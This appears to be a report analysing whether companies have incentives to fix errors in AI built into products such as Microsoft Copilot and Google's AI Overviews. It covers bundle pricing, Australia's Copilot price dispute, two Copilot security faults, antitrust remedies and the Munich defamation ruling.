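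Package pricing can reduce the revenue Microsoft risks losing because of errors, even when a customer is free to leave. Suppose Copilot costs $30 a month on its own, a package that includes it costs $99, and the rest of the package would cost $87 if bought separately. A customer who drops Copilot from the package then saves only $12. If errors have reduced Copilot's value for that customer to $15 a month, the customer would cancel a separate licence but keep the package. Microsoft would lose the sale only if the value fell below $12.

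Usage-based billing partly restores the employee's power to leave a product. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) says that the licence still covers everyday use of Copilot, but advanced features such as Cowork and Autopilot now cost credits. An employee who stops using Autopilot reduces Microsoft's revenue that day, without needing permission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described usage-based billing as spending "tied directly to the value these agents deliver".

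If an agent botches a task and the employee runs it again, the employer presumably pays twice, so an error can raise the vendor's revenue in the short term. Google faces the same problem when worse results make people search more often. An employer that watches its bill closely will eventually object, but it has to distinguish repeated attempts from useful work.

Another reason for Microsoft to improve Copilot is that most of its business customers haven't bought it yet. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) reports that Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, or 3.3% of its business seats. By July it had 30 million. Microsoft 365 had 470 million seats in October, so roughly 440 million were still without Copilot. If better answers led customers to buy it for 1% of those seats at $18 a month each, Microsoft would earn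 about $950 million more a year.

These potential buyers will respond only to errors they notice in a trial or hear about from other customers. A trial might reveal a wrong delivery date, but it probably won't reveal that Copilot leaves a clause out of one contract summary in a thousand.

Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) reports that from December businesses can also buy Copilot without an underlying Microsoft 365 subscription. Businesses that do so can cancel Copilot without giving up Word, and they will probably compare it with ChatGPT or Claude before they buy. If many businesses take up the offer, Microsoft will have more customers who care mainly about the AI.

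### The cheaper plan in Australia

Home users buy their own software, so they show what happens when a company adds AI to a subscription and the buyer is also the user. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family in Australia. At subscribers' next renewal, the annual price would rise from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family.

A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, Microsoft told them in two emails and a blog post that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. It didn't mention the Classic plans, which kept the existing features at the old price, without Copilot. Subscribers saw the Classic plans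 only after they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

People therefore had to start cancelling to learn that they could keep their subscription without the AI. Some who did so described the hidden plan on forums such as Reddit or reported it to the ACCC, which called the information critical to its investigation. In Hirschman's terms, a few customers' attempted exit gave the others information they could use to exercise voice.

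The case is about prices, but it also bears on the incentive to fix errors. An open choice between the two plans would have shown Microsoft how many people thought Copilot was worth A$40 or A$50 a year. Microsoft would have lost A$108 million to A$135 million a year if all 2.7 million customers had chosen the Classic plans, or A$11 million to A$14 million if a tenth had. It could have reduced those losses by making Copilot better. The ACCC told the court that hiding the Classic plans had "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration", according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

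From January 2025, subscribers could turn Copilot off, but they paid the same price either way. Microsoft also warned that the Classic plans might not get new features. Someone who switched to one because of Copilot's errors could therefore miss improvements to Word as well.

Microsoft (2025) apologised on 6 November, ten days after the ACCC filed its case, and admitted that it "could have been clearer". It offered to refund the price difference to subscribers who switched to a Classic plan by 31 December 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users* reports that some subscribers received a faulty link. The ACCC welcomed the refunds but continued to seek penalties.

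Microsoft admits in its defence that the emails and the blog post left out the Classic plans. It argues that the plans were a "retention offer" for people who were already cancelling, and that subscribers expect software to change. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis, finds Microsoft's main arguments weak, because a company that sets out customers' choices can mislead them by omitting a cheaper one. The court had not ruled by 20 July 2026, when Maddocks published its analysis.

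Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into similar renewals that month. A Personal plan in Britain costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

### Two faults that exposed information

Business customers care a great deal about who can read their documents, so Microsoft should respond quickly when Copilot mishandles them. Two fairly well-documented faults allow a rough check of whether it does.

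| Fault | What could happen | When Microsoft knew | Repair | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | An outsider could obtain information through Copilot without the user doing anything | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| Confidential emails | Copilot Chat summarised emails that it should have left alone | 21 January 2026 | Began in February 2026 | Customer alert on 3 February, press report two weeks later |

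Aim Security, which discovered EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the repair to May. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

The repair took between three and five months, though the exact dates are uncertain. The browser makers in Jo's study took 100 days on average and patched severe flaws sooner than mild ones. By that standard, the repair was slow for such a serious flaw, but this kind of attack on AI assistants was new and may have taken longer to understand.

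The second fault involved emails that employers had labelled confidential. Companies can set rules that keep Copilot away from emails with such labels, but Copilot Chat summarised some of them anyway, from users' Sent and Draft folders but apparently not their inboxes, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* explains.

Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* says the bug was detected on 21 January 2026. It quotes Microsoft as saying that its access controls had "remained intact", which suggests that Copilot didn't show the emails to people who had no right to read them. Microsoft later deployed a fix worldwide for business customers, but about four weeks after detection, the fix still hadn't reached all of them.

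In its alert of 3 February, Microsoft told customers only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator who read this might have thought the problem was clumsy summaries, not a failure of the company's confidentiality rules. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* suggests that the wording helped the fault escape wider notice until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks after the alert. A buyer with a large contract can put pressure on Microsoft only if it knows what went wrong, and here it depended on Microsoft for that information.

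Once customers understood the fault, they were in a strong position, because nobody could dispute that Copilot had broken a rule they had set. An administrator could also check the repair by labelling a test email and asking Copilot about it. Copilot's other mistakes seldom break such a clear rule. If it summarises a permitted email and gets the delivery date wrong, the employer has no setting to point to and no simple test for the next email. Large buyers probably press Microsoft harder on confidentiality than on accuracy, partly because confidentiality faults are easier to prove and test for, and partly because they care more about confidentiality.

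### An official report on Microsoft's security

The American government put Microsoft under unusually direct pressure in 2024. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for American officials, including the commerce secretary. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the government had set up to study serious hacks, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

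The State Department, a Microsoft customer, had detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed records of who had opened which emails, and its staff noticed suspicious activity in those records. Customers with cheaper licences didn't have them. In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to give more customers access to the records at no extra charge, so a large buyer's complaint benefited smaller ones.

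In May 2024, a month after the report, Nadella told employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft also announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of their bonuses. Microsoft had already started a security programme in November 2023, but it linked pay to security only after the report.

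The Board could therefore put pressure on Microsoft in a way that few dissatisfied customers could, since hardly any government department could have replaced Microsoft's software within a year. It had access to Microsoft's staff, published an account that rivals and journalists could quote, and embarrassed the company in front of one of its largest customers. Microsoft might have lost some government business if it had ignored the findings, and the report probably worked partly by making that threat more believable.

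The effect on Microsoft's products is less clear. Only 17 days after Nadella's message to employees, Microsoft announced Recall, and security researchers soon exposed its weaknesses. In July 2025, Microsoft's first patch for a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, failed to close the hole completely, and attackers broke into hundreds of organisations. The new pay rules may still have helped, since Microsoft might have made more mistakes without them. The Board can't check, because the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

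The same approach could work for AI errors if an official body had the power to examine a company's failures and publish its findings. What the body measured would matter a lot, because a bonus tied to security gives an executive a reason to prevent another EchoLeak but no direct reason to care whether Copilot gets delivery dates right.

### Employees who prefer another assistant

Employees can sometimes persuade their employer to pay for a rival product. The drug company Amgen announced in 2024 that it would buy Copilot for 20,000 employees. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Amgen had since expanded its use of ChatGPT, partly because employees said it helped them with research and with summarising scientific documents. They still used Copilot for work in Microsoft programs such as Outlook and Teams.

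That division of labour shows how far the host product protects Copilot from competition. Copilot has an advantage when a task depends on emails and meetings already stored with Microsoft, but much less of one when an employee can paste a document into any assistant. Microsoft should therefore be under more pressure to improve Copilot's summaries of scientific papers than its summaries of Teams meetings.

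Amgen is only one company, and Copilot grew elsewhere. Paid seats doubled in the first half of 2026, and Copilot had more than five times as many daily users in October as a year earlier. Some of that growth came from discounts and from employers handing out more licences. But having a licence doesn't make people open Copilot every day, so many employees must find it useful enough to keep using.

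Competition from rivals may have prompted some of Microsoft's changes to Copilot. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's. By October 2026, 90% of Copilot requests used an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task. Nadella said this makes the models compete for every request. Microsoft can therefore benefit from another company's improvements without training a better model itself. But the automatic mode also considers speed and cost, so it won't always choose the most accurate model.

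In September 2026 Microsoft also previewed a Copilot app that merges its separate consumer and workplace apps (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). Consumers can easily choose ChatGPT instead, so Microsoft will have to keep improving the merged app for them, and office workers should get some of the same fixes. Competition for consumers would give Microsoft less reason to fix the parts that only businesses use, such as Copilot's search through a company's files.

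Microsoft reported in October that user satisfaction with Copilot had risen by nearly 20% in three months, to its highest level yet. That fits the idea that competition has led to improvement, but the figure is Microsoft's own, and employees might just be pleased that Copilot has become faster.

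## Regulation and liability as sources of pressure

When too few customers leave over an AI error to make fixing it profitable, governments and courts can add pressure. In the earlier formula, rules that make switching easier raise d, the share of users an error drives away, and liability raises L, the legal cost. But a rule that raises d or L can still reward companies only for fixing individual cases.

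### The remedies in the Google search case

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, barred the company from making exclusive distribution deals but let it keep paying Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make its search engine the default. The payments come to tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. Google is also allowed to pay for default placement of its generative AI products, such as Gemini. A phone maker that takes the money can still install a rival's assistant, because the deal can't be exclusive.

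Mehta allowed the payments partly because Google's distributors might suffer without them, and partly because generative AI companies seemed likely to put pressure on Search. If competition doesn't recover, the court may reconsider banning the payments.

The expectation that AI would become a stronger rival to Google has held up fairly well. In 2025, an industry estimate put ChatGPT's search-like prompts at 38 million a day, or about 0.25% of Google's daily searches. By November 2026, OpenAI claimed the proportion was a fifth. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show an eightyfold rise. But ChatGPT is clearly a stronger rival than it was when Mehta ruled, which puts more pressure on Google to fix the errors that users notice.

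Google also has to share some data with competitors. It collects as much information about searches and clicks in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years. Rivals will get the list of pages in Google's index only once, and data about users' searches at least twice, up to a limit that the court had not yet set. Google doesn't have to share the user data it uses to train the AI in Search. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds this puzzling, since the same ruling says AI Overviews may have strengthened Google's position. The shared data could help a rival improve its links more than its AI answers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already provides for similar sharing every quarter, and few competitors are known to buy the data.

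Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the courts have let Google keep its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in the case.

Both sides have appealed, so the remedies could still become stricter or disappear. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments. State enforcers argue that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with the profits of its past illegal conduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it competed on the merits and wants the whole verdict overturned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly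 asked for oral arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

### Inquiries into Microsoft's bundles

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and is due to finish by February 2027. It will then decide whether Microsoft has "strategic market status". Engadget notes that this status doesn't imply wrongdoing, but it would give the CMA more freedom to intervene.

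In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating Microsoft since late 2024. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the agency had demanded information from at least half a dozen competitors. Some of the questions were about Microsoft bundling AI and security software into Windows and Office. The FTC had made no decision at that point, and its inquiries don't always lead to a case.

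A rule about prices could affect accuracy, though neither inquiry is about accuracy. In the earlier example, Copilot cost $30 a month on its own, yet a customer who dropped it from a package saved only $12. If a regulator made Microsoft take the full $30 off, a customer who valued Copilot at only $15 because of its errors would now drop it, and Microsoft would have more reason to fix them.

Microsoft could instead comply by cutting the separate price to $12. Customers would save money, but Microsoft would have no more to lose from errors than before. Even the stricter version of the rule would reward Microsoft only for fixing mistakes that buyers notice.

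The FTC has looked at whether Microsoft cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft did, dissatisfied customers may have one fewer independent product to choose from.

### Britain's rules for Google Search

The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025 and has since imposed or proposed several rules.

| Measure | What Google has to do | Status on 5 November 2026 |
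| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher controls | Let publishers keep their content out of AI features in Search, and credit them with clear links | Imposed on 3 June, with nine months to comply |
| Fair ranking | Rank results by objective criteria, including in AI Overviews, and deal with businesses' complaints about ranking | Imposed on 17 June, with six months to comply |
| User choice | Offer a choice of search services on Android and in Chrome, and repeat the offer every year | Proposed, with a decision expected by the end of 2026 |

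In September, the CMA (2026) revised its user-choice proposal for Google search so that AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear among the options. It was still analysing the responses on 5 November (Wraight, 2026).

A choice screen at setup has little effect on Google's market share, and it comes before users have seen the product get worse. The yearly prompt would partly solve the timing problem. Someone who lost patience with AI Overviews would get an easy chance to leave within a year, and the prompt would also reach people who never think about their search engine. In the earlier example, inattention cut the share of users who left over an error from 2% to 1.3%, and a yearly prompt could reverse much of that drop. Including AI assistants among the choices should also help, since many Google users have already tried ChatGPT.

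None of these measures lets a user keep Google Search and switch off AI Overviews. An off switch would respect people's wishes, but it might also weaken the pressure to improve. The users who care most about accuracy would probably be the first to use it, and they would then have less reason to complain or leave. The shippers who abandoned Hirschman's railway also had less reason to complain, but Google, unlike the railway, would keep earning revenue from these users through advertising. The switch would create more pressure if Google also had to publish how many people turned AI Overviews off.

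Publishers will get an opt-out that users lack. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CMA requires Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and the fine-tuning of AI models, and that Google plans to offer these controls worldwide. The BBC could not opt out of Apple's notification summaries and had to rely on complaints. If Google's AI kept misrepresenting a newspaper's articles, the newspaper could withhold them until the AI improved.

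One newspaper's withdrawal wouldn't fix the model, which would go on misrepresenting everyone else. If many careful publishers left, Google's AI might also have to rely on worse sources. The harm could be small, since Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than others. For the same reason, the requirement to credit publishers with clear links may improve citations throughout Search without making the answers more accurate.

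### Links and answers in law

Search engines have long had legal protection when a page they link to contains a falsehood. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. German courts have held a search engine responsible for a linked page only after it learned of an obvious violation. The courts reasoned that nobody could check every page on the web, and that people couldn't use the web without search engines.

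These protections fit an AI Overview badly. If a website calls a plumber a crook and Google links to it, the plumber can sue the website. But if Google's AI combines reviews of two plumbers and accuses the wrong one, no website has made the accusation.

Something similar happened to two Munich publishing companies in January 2026. When people typed one publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies and to "subscription traps", which sign customers up for paid subscriptions without their knowledge. None of the pages it cited made that connection.

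In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court ruled on 28 May that the Overview was Google's own statement. Google's AI had arranged the material in its own words and headings, and had added claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also found that the usual reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply. Google can't easily check whether other people's websites are accurate, but it can compare its own answer with the sources. People can also still search the web without AI Overviews.

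Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the Overview to the front page of a newspaper, whose publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. It also said Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the statement and nobody at Google held the opinion.

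The ruling removes protection that Google had in Germany since the early 2000s, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz compares it with a second German decision on AI output, which took a different approach but applied the same principle. When an answer counts as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written it.

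The Munich decision is an interim injunction from a regional court, and Google said in June that it would appeal. A higher court could still restore the old protection.

### What the Munich injunction makes Google do

The judgment also records how Google handled a complaint made directly to it, whereas press coverage prompted its better-known repairs. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the Overview still made similar accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February, about three weeks after the lawyers first wrote. By comparison, it removed the two liver-test Overviews within nine days of the Guardian's report.

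By the time of the judgment, the Overview had changed to tell users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the court had no need to act because the old text no longer appeared. The court disagreed because the answers vary and the accusations might return. If they do, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Twelve maximum fines would total €3 million, about the cost of the general fix in the earlier example.

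The court also held that the publishers didn't have to name a particular search phrase, since they objected to the statements themselves. Blocking one phrase, as Google did with the liver tests, would therefore be a risky way to comply. But Google could still make a fairly narrow fix by showing no Overviews for searches that mention these two publishers.

The incentive for a general fix comes from the many other companies that might sue. If higher courts adopt the Munich reasoning, Google may find it cheaper to check every Overview against its sources than to wait for lawyers' letters. Xu and colleagues found that the linked pages didn't support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, so such a check would catch many unsupported claims. It would miss errors that the AI repeated from its sources.

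### Rulings in the United States

American courts have not gone as far. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit against Google. Starbuck alleges Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault and falsely linked him to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge applied ordinary defamation law at this early stage and left the new questions about AI for later.

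Bard was a chatbot that people chose to open, so a ruling against Google would affect standalone assistants as well as built-in features. Liability isn't specific to bundling, but it could matter more for bundled products because their users are less able to punish errors by leaving.

Other American lawsuits over AI Overviews are about lost traffic. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google under antitrust law, and Mehta ruled against both at the end of September 2026. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, explains that their claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. A federal court had dismissed a similar suit earlier in the year. Even if Chegg and Penske had won, Google would have had little reason to make its answers more accurate, since a correct summary can take as many readers from a website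 as a wrong one.

### Which victims can sue

Defamation law protects the person an answer is about, even if someone else asked the question. A publisher that searches for its own name will immediately recognise a false accusation and can take a screenshot. By contrast, a parent who sued over a wrong drug dose would have to prove which answer Google gave that day and that it made the child ill, even though the same search might now give a different one.

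Defamation law also covers only damaging falsehoods. The Munich court refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because doing so isn't disreputable in itself and the publishers hadn't shown the claim to be untrue.

Companies therefore have a stronger legal reason to fix false accusations than false medical advice. That may help explain why Google is cautious about some subjects but shows Overviews for nearly every health question, though the Munich ruling is too recent to have caused the difference.

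If injured readers could sue successfully, even a small chance of having to pay damages would give a product's owner more reason to fix its errors. In the earlier example, a bundled product did $500 million of harm a year, its owner lost $10 million from departing users, and a fix cost $20 million. The owner would make the fix if it expected to pay for more than 2% of the harm. For the standalone assistant, which did $5 million of harm, the same 2% would add only $100,000 to its owner's expected losses. Liability grows with the number of people harmed, so it works best on the products with the widest reach.

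### Making errors public

Few current rules reveal how often built-in AI is wrong. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority. The Munich court noted that this right adds to other legal remedies, but found nothing in the Act that could settle the publishers' claim. An authority that collected many complaints might see a pattern that no single user could. CERT/CC does similar work for security flaws, and vendors respond faster to its reports.

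In Britain, Google must now publish compliance reports with data every six months for the first year. These will cover matters such as publisher controls, not error rates. The CMA also requires Google to create a complaints process for businesses that think it has ranked them unfairly. The Munich publishers could have used a similar process for false statements. But a complaints process mostly encourages companies to fix individual errors, because they can close each complaint by correcting a single answer.

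To reward general fixes, a regulator would have to measure unreported errors. Each year it could test AI Overviews on several thousand new questions, kept secret beforehand so that Google couldn't prepare for them, and publish the share of wrong answers by subject. The CMA can already make rules to ensure "trust and transparency" in Google's search services, so it may have the power to order such tests.

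Lawsuits can expose a company's incentives even when they aren't about accuracy. The public learned from an antitrust trial that Google had tested showing worse search results in 2020. Starbuck's suit could similarly reveal when Google learned of Bard's false claims and how it responded.

The prospect of new rules may also speed up fixes somewhat, if AI companies behave like the software vendors that patched flaws faster under legislative pressure.

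### Arguments against intervention

Users benefit a lot from AI inside the products they already use. Copilot can find a delivery date in last month's emails because it works inside Outlook. An AI Overview appears directly above links that readers can check. If a regulator forced companies to separate their AI from their main products, users would lose some of this convenience and might not get better answers. In the Which? test, AI Overviews scored higher than ChatGPT. Google's work on its standalone assistant also improves Search because the two share models. A strict separation could end that benefit.

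This is a good argument against banning bundles, but a weaker one against yearly choice prompts or separate prices, because those leave the integrated product available to anyone who wants it.

Liability has a more serious drawback, because a company can avoid it by saying less. Suppose Google earns a tenth of a cent more from showing an Overview than from showing only links. One fine of €250,000 would cancel the gain from 250 million Overviews. Google might then stop answering any question about whether a business is honest. That would protect the Munich publishers, but it would also remove accurate warnings about companies that do run subscription traps. Those companies also have a strong incentive to send Google lawyers' letters.

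Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could respond to a final defeat by removing AI Overviews in Germany. That would be messy, but Search would still work. A chatbot maker has no links to fall back on and might leave the country. Strict liability would therefore raise L, but it could also lower d by hurting standalone assistants more than built-in features, which would leave dissatisfied Google users with fewer alternatives.

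Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court replied that Google had neither explained this nor given evidence for it. The claim seems exaggerated, since Google already withholds AI Overviews on many searches and could check the rest against their sources. But smaller companies may find such checks harder to afford.

The court also mentioned a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an Overview only after someone pointed out a possible violation. It didn't need to decide whether to apply that rule, because the publishers had complained twice. The rule would give Google less reason to withhold useful answers, but it would also encourage Google to wait for complaints and fix each case separately. Legislators could avoid some of that by reserving the rule for companies that check their answers against the sources before publishing them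 and let outsiders test how well those checks work.
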